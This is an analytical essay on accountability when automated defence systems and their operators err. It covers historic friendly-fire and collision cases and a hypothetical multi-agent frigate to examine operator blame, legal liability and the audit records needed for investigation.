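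Rogers told his superiors that he meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. They agreed, knowing only what his ship had reported, but he was still unsure and waited until it was about 10 miles away. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and had decided that it was not a threat.

The Navy disciplined nobody. A senior reviewer proposed a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the ship's air defence, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected it. Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his time as captain. American officials partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. They admitted only years later that the cruiser had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters. In 1996, the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International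 Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals to coordinate their instructions, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

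Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, controlled the airspace. Its controller in Zurich, Peter Nielsen, was working at two desks because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the visual warning of approaching conflicts for maintenance, and the main telephone lines were also down. Nielsen was handling a delayed flight on the other screen and noticed the conflict late.

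| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Nielsen tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Nielsen repeats his instruction to descend |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. One of the pilots pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller's instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Nielsen could not see the TCAS instructions. He thought he had solved the problem and went back to the delayed flight. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 52 of them children.

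German investigators found that the international guidance, the national rules and the airlines' manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the pilots did not simply break a clear rule. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise.

This rule takes a decision away from people, for good reason. The two TCAS units had coordinated a solution, and the controller unknowingly disrupted it by giving an order to one aircraft. The pilots also could not check in half a minute which order was right. But the rule leaves the pilots at the controls, and it works only because somebody decided in advance which source they should follow.

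In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent manslaughter and acquitted four others. Three managers received 12-month suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a suspended fine. Nielsen never stood trial. Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, stabbed him to death at his home in February 2004 and went to prison for it. A German court ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Russian airline for handing control of the airspace to a Swiss company without a proper legal basis.

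### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq. Small Wars Journal (2025) recounts that the shootdown killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, and that an inquiry found faults in the identification logic, procedures and equipment.

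Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path met the criteria for one. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria were too broad for Iraq because they covered missiles from all over the world. The battery queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply, probably because of a power fault on the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were the target and fired in self-defence.

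The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider air picture that other units had. The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew could not tell whether they were facing an aircraft or a real missile, and waiting would have been very dangerous if it was a missile.

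On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the unit had kept its launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person made them ready. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare for an engagement. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired. If this account is right, the soldiers thought the system still needed their approval to fire after the launchers were made ready, when it could already fire automatically.

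A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that Patriot was built for a very different situation. Its largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Iraq fired few ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare classification error was likely to kill someone. The task force wanted more operator oversight and a better shared picture of the airspace. Neither government appears to have prosecuted anyone for the two shootdowns.

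Investigators could at least work out what caused the software's mistake. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace how an input led to an output. That is much harder with software that learns from data. But tracing an error afterwards does not help a crew that is unaware of it when the track appears, as happened on USS Gettysburg.

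### Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony*, a notice from the U.S. Navy (2025), describes the cruiser as the air and missile defence commander for the carrier's strike group. So the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was responsible for protecting the other ships as well as his own.

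The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. It omits much about who did what but covers the months of preparation as well as the shot.

#### Before the attack

The cruiser Gettysburg and the aircraft of the carrier Truman had little practice working together. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the Truman launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

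The Gettysburg took no part in planning those strikes. Members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times reports that the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air-defence plan, and that some of the units involved never received the plan.

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an American official saying the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Surprised, Hodges called his superiors to object. There were now more friendly aircraft around his ship than he had planned for, in an area where enemy missiles had been arriving.

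#### The missing identifications

Two systems should have shown the cruiser's crew that the jets were friendly. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded query to an aircraft, whose equipment replies automatically. Link 16 is a data network over which aircraft and ships report their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. That evening, Link 16 was down for about three hours, but it was back up more than two hours before the shots.

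TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes watchstanders who described IFF replies that were out of date, missing from the display, or inconsistent with the radar picture that the ships shared. CAPSS, an Indian defence research centre, says that the cruiser had known problems with IFF, Link 16 and its shared radar network when it deployed. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that its members did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning.

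Other sensors were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. Observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so when their system labelled the two jets "unknown" as they came towards the ships, the team inferred that they were hostile and concluded that they were anti-ship missiles.

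In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that when a strike group is under attack, its ships are expected to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. He explains that a positive reply to the most secure IFF query would have prevented the cruiser from firing. When the reply was lost, the jet lost that protection and remained a target.

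Eyer says that software on the cruiser sometimes delayed three kinds of identification message, and that nobody had told the crew. He also describes three people who had correctly identified the jet as friendly. One operator on the Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised its radar emissions and pressed a button to report them, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. Eyer was writing in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. The investigation supports his account of the IFF and Link 16 faults, but his account of the three people is less certain.

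#### Almost five minutes

The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew watched one climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then a missile heading for their own aircraft. They lit the afterburners and were about to eject when the missile's motor burned out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

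On the carrier, the strike group's staff already had reason to suspect a mistake. Air Force Times reports that the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a supposed enemy missile, and that a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the strike group's commander, could have cancelled the engagement or ordered a cease-fire, but investigators found that he did neither for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

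The Navy calls this arrangement "command by negation", and it put the battle watch captain on the loop while Hodges was in it. An order within the first half-minute or so might have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet. After that, both missiles were in the air, but the rest of the five minutes still mattered because the cruiser was tracking a third friendly jet, which it also targeted but did not fire on.

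Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The watchstanders lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up until somebody listens. The investigators acknowledged that physical and psychological strain may also have affected the cruiser's watch team.

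#### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. They accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. But they still faulted him for the decision because he had been in a position to understand and reduce the problems with equipment and training.

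Task & Purpose, the Washington Times and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quote investigators as calling the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", but TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The first wording is almost certainly correct, since several outlets give it independently. The difference matters a little, because calling the decision irresponsible would suggest carelessness rather than poor judgement.

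Accounts also differ on whether the equipment contributed. The Aviationist says no mechanical failure did, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The finding that TWZ quotes lists the condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, so the equipment did contribute. Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is somewhat harsh on sailors who had not been told about the fault, but fairer to those who had seen the system fail repeatedly.

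Besides faulting the captain, the investigation found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stepped in to stop the shot at the second jet. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention Hodges's decision. It attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group.

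Vice Admiral George Wikoff went further when he signed off on the report. "As the Fleet Commander, I failed to effectively assess the total risk," he wrote, referring to the strike group's equipment and proficiency in combat conditions. He thought a proper assessment would have led to more questions and better support for the ships. This was perhaps the plainest public admission by any senior person in these four cases. Whether it had any consequences for him is unknown.

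#### Who lost what

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Some reports say that he "was relieved", a term the Navy uses for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. According to the Navy's notice, which does not mention the shootdown, Captain John Lucas relieved him at a ceremony at sea. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Navy officials said the change was on schedule. Hodges had taken command in February 2023, and the Washington Times calls two years a standard tour.

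The handover was therefore probably routine. It also happened while the investigation was still under way, so we can infer little from it about what the Navy did to him later. Eyer, a former colleague, is sure that his career is over, but that is a prediction.

The public cannot check who was held to account for the mishaps during the USS Harry S. Truman's deployment, because the Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior official said that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved". According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, these actions could range from requiring someone to requalify for a watch position to procedures under military law. The official felt no obligation to publish the results.

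The Navy was more open about the Truman's collision with a merchant ship in February 2025. About a week later, it announced that it had removed the carrier's captain, Dave Snowden, because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and Congress need to know who was held accountable for the lost jets. Investigators looking into how details of the shootdown reached social media found that the aircrew were also upset about an apparent lack of accountability and of action to prevent a repeat.

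The public knows only that the captain was at fault. The Navy knows who was held to account for the shot, and it may have good reasons to keep a junior sailor's name out of the newspapers. But when an official says that every punishment was appropriate without saying what any of them was, people have to take the Navy's word for it.

The Navy says that it has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It has also started 15 training initiatives. Another F/A-18F that the Truman lost in May 2025 cost just over $60 million, so fixing the software for many ships cost less than one such jet. Spending that money earlier might have prevented the loss of the jet that night, and so paid for itself.

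Friendly fire has continued since then. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" without calling it friendly fire. It is too early to say whether a person, a machine or both got the target wrong.

### Which errors could a person have caught?

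People and machines contributed to these accidents in quite different proportions.

| Case | Error from equipment | Error from people | Who had better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Altitude trend hard to see | Wrong code; false reports of a descent | The frigate Sides |
| Überlingen | Warning and telephones out of service | Conflict noticed late; order contradicted TCAS | Controllers in Karlsruhe |
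| Patriot (Tornado) | Aircraft classified as a missile; no IFF reply | Trusted the classification; fired early | Units with the wider air picture |
| Gettysburg | IFF replies missing; data links unreliable | Believed all jets had landed; warnings not pressed | Staff on the Truman |

The Tornado case is the strongest argument for a human check, because the machine made the central mistake, but the crew were in a poor position to check it. Someone at a headquarters with a list of returning aircraft could have caught the error if the battery could have reached them within a minute.

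People introduced the most damaging error on the Vincennes, and the altitude pictures in the later TADMUS display might have exposed it. But the ship would not necessarily have done better without people in the loop. Aegis had the right altitude but had not recognised the track as an airliner. Under an automatic rule to engage unidentified aircraft inside 20 miles, the ship would have fired sooner than it did under Rogers. Because he hesitated, the aircraft flew about ten miles closer before he fired, which gave the crew more time to discover the mistake, but they did not discover it.

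In the last 43 seconds before the Überlingen collision, the controller's order was the problem, and requiring pilots to follow TCAS was the right remedy. Earlier, a second controller at the unstaffed desk could well have noticed the conflict in time to resolve it with an ordinary instruction. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did notice it about two minutes before the collision, but they telephoned Zurich repeatedly and could not get through.

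Gettysburg's equipment lost the jets' identities, and people wrongly believed that no friendly aircraft were still in the air. Either error might have been harmless without the other. The watch would have found a missing IFF reply suspicious if they had known that jets were still returning, and a working IFF would have shown them that not all the jets had landed.

In each case, people outside the room or cockpit had better information than those making the decision. Another approver beside Rogers or Hodges would probably have helped little, since that person would have heard the same reports and looked at the same screens. A direct line to someone with a separate source of information would have been more useful, along with a rule that crews hold fire after a credible report of a friendly or civilian aircraft until somebody has checked the report. The risk of such a rule is that a false report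 could keep a crew from firing at a real missile. The Truman's staff had a working radio circuit and the authority to order a cease-fire, and using both would have carried little risk.

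## Who should be accountable when the operator has no real chance to decide?

The captain of the Gettysburg, whom the Navy found at fault, made the decision to fire. On a more automated ship, an officer might only be able to object. Suppose a frigate runs four software agents. One combines sensor readings into tracks, one identifies them, one ranks the threats, and one proposes a weapon. That morning, the captain authorised the system to engage fast, unidentified tracks unless the officer on watch vetoes the shot within nine seconds, roughly the time available against a missile flying at 900 metres a second.

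A jet from the frigate's own navy then returns from a mission with a broken transponder, so it doesn't answer the ship's identification query. The identification agent passes on "no friendly reply". The ranking agent treats this as a sign of a hostile aircraft, the weapon agent proposes an interceptor, and the countdown begins. The officer is on the radio to another ship. She turns to the prompt with four seconds left, sees a red symbol and a recommendation to engage, and does nothing, so the interceptor launches and kills the pilot.

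Earlier choices had made this more likely. The navy had left the watch one person short and had never given the crew an exercise in which the software was wrong. The supplier knew from tests how the ranking agent treated missing replies, but mentioned it only in a technical note that the navy never forwarded to the ship. The supplier had also set the veto window at nine seconds for every target, with the navy's approval, although a jet flying at 300 metres a second would have left the officer about a minute to decide.

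### The officer and the moral crumple zone

The officer's screen did not show that the whole case against the jet rested on a missing reply, so she could have pressed the veto button only on a hunch. To convict her of dereliction of duty under US military law, prosecutors would have to prove at least negligence, which is difficult when a careful officer might have done the same. The navy needs much less proof to end her career, and the log will identify her as the person who had a veto and did not use it.

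Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the pattern that Green later saw in the Detroit arrest. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish writes about public perceptions of fault, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, although she thinks these perceptions can influence liability.

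One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error in early headlines. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

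Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish's best point here is that an autopilot is certified as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the equipment has by definition worked, so the failure can only be the pilot's. The frigate's supplier could make the same defence, since its software displayed the prompt for the full nine seconds.

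Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software after months of inquiries. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. The frigate officer is at risk of being blamed because the loss of a jet makes the news within hours and her veto button makes it look as though she could have prevented it.

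An operator who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over may still have done something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Police concluded that the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver deserved some blame, but Uber had given her the difficult job of watching a machine that rarely needs help.

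Boardman and McNeish offer a fairer way to judge such an operator in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl. It sets out six dimensions of human control developed by a NATO team: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. The frigate officer had some freedom of choice and some ability to affect the system, but almost none of the other four. She should have to explain what she saw and did, but punishing her would be unfair unless she had neglected something within her power, such as staying at her post.

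### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what it takes for people to remain in control of a machine that acts without them. They build on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

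The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change appropriately if the reasons or facts were different. One example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it gave the right answer only until someone showed it a husky in snow.

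The frigate's system has a similar flaw. The captain's reason for firing is that an aircraft is hostile, but the software responds to speed and a missing reply. These usually accompany hostility, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder can be misclassified, like the husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a reasonable level of reliability, so one mistake does not prove that the system fails the condition. Somebody has to decide what level is reasonable. If the software engaged every friendly jet that failed to reply, it would clearly fail for that group, even if it were right about 99.9% of all aircraft.

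The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may have been unable to avoid the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

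Nobody on or behind the frigate both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does. The supplier's engineer knows how the software treats a missing transponder reply, but assumes that the navy will deal with it. The captain accepts that he will answer for the system, but believes that it can distinguish a broken transponder from an enemy. The officer expects to be blamed and knows the least about the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a nearly identical case, in which programmers understand the limits and commanders accept the responsibility, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. On the frigate, the engineer might have closed that gap by briefing the captain for ten minutes.

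The tracing condition helps find such failures before an accident. It is less useful for dividing responsibility afterwards, because one well-informed person is enough to satisfy it, and several others may have made worse decisions. It also gives operators a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible. The officer could have asked at the start of her watch what the veto prompt would show her. If nobody could tell her, the fault lies mainly with the people who supplied and approved the screen.

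### The captain's advance authorisation

The captain had hours to think, could consult his staff, and could have left the system waiting for approval, so his authorisation is a much better candidate for the accountable decision than the officer's silence. Boardman and McNeish accept that advance control may be the only feasible kind when the system must respond faster than a supervisor can, and give close-in defence as an example.

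Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a stronger version of the argument, made by the legal scholar Mark Roorda. He argues that if commanders properly follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, responsibility traces back to that culpable decision. In either case somebody is accountable, even though nobody approves the individual attack.

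Critics such as Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro reply that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. No commander can foresee every situation the weapon will meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's general point that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that today's commanders know enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess first, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to tampering, the training of its operators, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately. A commander may be unable to assess all this even if a rule requires him to consider it.

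Nobody can foresee every use, but a captain does need to foresee that some friendly aircraft will fail to reply. After the incidents involving the British Tornado in 2003 and the Gettysburg in 2024, any captain should ask what the software does in that case, and he can fairly be blamed if he doesn't. If he asked and the supplier gave him a wrong answer, most of the blame belongs to the supplier. If something happened that no reasonable captain would have thought of, he still owes an explanation, but the navy or the state should bear the cost.

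The captain can also limit how much he has to foresee by authorising the system for a shorter time. Suppose a friendly aircraft comes within range once every ten hours on average, and the system wrongly engages one in a thousand. A 30-day authorisation covers about 72 such aircraft and has a 7% chance of at least one wrong engagement. A two-hour authorisation has a chance of about 0.02%. Renewing it automatically every two hours would lose the whole benefit, so the captain has to leave it off when no attack is likely. Boardman and McNeish also mention conditions under which the system must stop, and the obvious one here is a report that friendly aircraft are returning or that identification equipment is failing.

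The US Navy could hold him accountable under its regulations on commanding officers. The law of war is harder to apply. The Cove bases its proposals for AI-assisted strikes on command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which cover commanders who fail to prevent or punish breaches by their subordinates. Shooting down one's own jet by mistake is generally not such a breach, and software is not a subordinate that a commander can discipline.

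### The navy, the supplier and the state

The navy knew that the watch was short-staffed and that the crew had never practised with faulty software. It could have added a sailor, changed the exercises or sent the technical note to the ship. The Swiss managers convicted after Überlingen had made comparable staffing decisions, but armed forces have more legal protection than an air traffic control company. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* decision, US service members and their families generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with the member's service.

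British law leaves more room for claims about equipment and training. *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) arose in part from an incident in Iraq in which one British tank fired on another. The claimants said that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and recognition training. The UK Supreme Court let the claims go to trial, reasoning that combat immunity does not cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield. This limit is sensible because the people who made those decisions had time to consider them.

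The supplier had known about the problem for longest. It could have changed how the ranking agent handled missing replies, put the missing reply on the officer's screen, or lengthened the veto window for slower targets. An ordinary manufacturer might expect to lose a lawsuit over that. Military suppliers in the United States have a special defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards. The supplier is protected from claims over a design defect if three things are true:

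- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The navy's approval of the nine-second window would help the supplier. The ranking agent's treatment of missing replies is harder to defend, because if the agent learned that behaviour from data, there may be no precise specification that it conformed to. The parties would also argue about whether a technical note that never left an office counts as a warning.

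A supplier might avoid liability in court even if it was partly at fault. After a US Navy ship shot down Iran Air flight 655, relatives of the people killed sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because US law does not allow suits over combat activities in time of war. The navy can still hold a supplier to its contract or stop buying from it, but the navy may share the fault and prefer not to discuss it.

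The state chose to buy the system and send it to sea, and it has the most money. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, but this rule matters mainly when the victim is foreign. If the jet had belonged to a NATO ally, a 1951 agreement under which the allies waive many claims against one another would probably have applied. If it had been an airliner, the state might have paid compensation, as the United States eventually did to Iranian families. Relatives of the state's own pilot may receive a pension but no public hearing.

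In this scenario, the parties with the most time to prevent the accident are also the hardest to take to court.

| Party | Time it had | What it should have to explain | Main obstacle to liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Four seconds | What she saw and why she did nothing | Proof of negligence |
| Captain | Hours | Why his conditions covered aircraft that fail to reply | He never received the warning |
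| Navy | Months | The short watch, the training and the lost note | Bars on claims by service members |
| Supplier | Years | The treatment of missing replies and the fixed window | Contractor and combat defences |
| State | Years | Why it bought and deployed the system | Immunity, and waivers between allies |

### A law that starts with the company

By contrast, under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. According to the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), each authorised vehicle must instead have a company legally responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the company can face civil sanctions and the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

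The user still has some duties. The car may issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set period, and the immunity normally ends when that period does. To rely on the immunity, the user must also prove that the feature was engaged at the time, so a reliable record from the vehicle is very important.

Under the Act, a vehicle does not count as driving itself if somebody has to monitor it to intervene. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a car authorised as self-driving and also rely on a person to catch its mistakes. The frigate's system would fail this test because its safety case relies on the officer's veto. Its supplier would have to show either that the system is safe without her or that she has a fair chance to act.

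The Act can hold individuals accountable for a different task, which is giving safety information to the government. Each company may have to nominate someone to answer for that information. If the company commits an offence by giving false information or withholding it, the nominated person also commits the offence unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. The offence is aggravated if the information would have revealed a heightened risk and that risk then results in a death or serious injury. A similar rule for military software would have given one of the supplier's executives a strong personal reason to make sure the warning reached the ship.

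Compensation is handled separately. *The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Truck and Bus Builder, 2025) notes that a 2018 Act had already made insurers liable for damage caused by automated vehicles. A victim can be paid without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

No one knows yet how well this will work. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport-technology association, shows that the statement was still a draft in September 2026. The model would also be hard to copy at sea. The British standard requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and a car that cannot handle a situation can usually pull over. Missile defence has no comparable benchmark, and a ship under attack has no similar way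 to stop safely.

The EU has a broader rule for civilian products. Its new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Software made of several agents seems a natural case for that presumption.

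### Why several agents hide the cause

Each of the frigate's agents arguably worked. The identification agent's message, "no friendly reply", was true because the jet did not reply. The ranking agent applied its usual rule, and the weapon agent chose a suitable weapon for a hostile aircraft. The error was that the sending and receiving agents interpreted the message differently.

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) describes the same problem in software that uses language models to interpret heart scans. A general agent may treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while a paediatric agent treats it as normal for a newborn. An agent can also lose information when it summarises a case for the next agent. Because language models are partly random, the same inputs may lead to different reasoning on another day. *The Governance Of AI-Driven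 Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that agents in battle management software can also behave in ways nobody programmed, which may corrupt their targeting and make responsibility harder to assign.

The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This test can mislead when several agents are involved. Suppose the jet's speed and heading would have been enough for the ranking agent to label it hostile, even without the missing reply. An investigator corrects the message and replays the event, and the ship still fires. She then restores the original message and corrects the rule about speed and heading instead, and the ship fires again. Neither error seems to matter when she tests them one at a time, but the ship holds fire when she corrects both.

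If each of four agents has one suspect behaviour, there are 15 combinations of corrections to try. With ten agents there are 1,023, and if the agents are partly random, she must replay each combination many times. Even then, she may only learn that an error raised the chance of firing from, say, 20% to 80%. That evidence is useful, but a court may struggle to use it to hold one supplier responsible, especially if different companies built the agents. Testing each agent separately before deployment would not have found the problem, which is why Boardman and McNeish want systems reassessed when somebody connects them.

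### What the record must hold

An investigator can replay the event only if the system saved enough of it. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose moving the approval step out of individual agents and into a separate component that they all use. When an agent reaches a decision point, it sends the component a request containing the current state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence, the limits that apply and the criteria for approval. The component determines whether a person is needed and, if so, what role they must hold, how to reach them and what kind of response to ask for. It then returns the decision, labelled as made by either a human or an automated process.

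The label is simple and would prevent a lot of argument, and a shared component gives investigators one place to look. But Cheng and Cheng report no experiment, and they designed it for office work, with an agent that waits for an answer. On the frigate, the countdown ran out while the officer was still looking at the screen, and neither "human" nor "automated" describes that properly. The record needs a third entry for no response, so that nobody can later present her silence as approval.

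Cheng and Cheng also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate them. That is risky where people are rushed, because rubber-stamping would also produce an excellent approval record. The navy could then use that record to remove the officer from the decision. An approval should count as evidence only if the person had time to examine the action and the approval turned out to be right.

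For the frigate, a useful record would contain at least the following:

| What to save | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Each agent's version, settings and inputs | Whether the software had changed since the captain authorised it |
| The original messages, including rejected proposals | Where "no friendly reply" turned into "hostile" |
| The officer's screen and other open tasks, with times | What she could have known in four seconds |
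| Her response: approval, veto or none | Whether she decided anything |
| The captain's conditions and the warnings he had received | Whether he could have foreseen the mistake |
| Known faults and the watch roster | What the navy had left her to cope with |

The Cove would add the model's confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target, and a flag if the training data were doubtful or the model had recently been updated. It also raises the question of whether a military should repeat its legal review of such software after each major update. Without a new review, the captain may have authorised a system that has changed since he was briefed on it.

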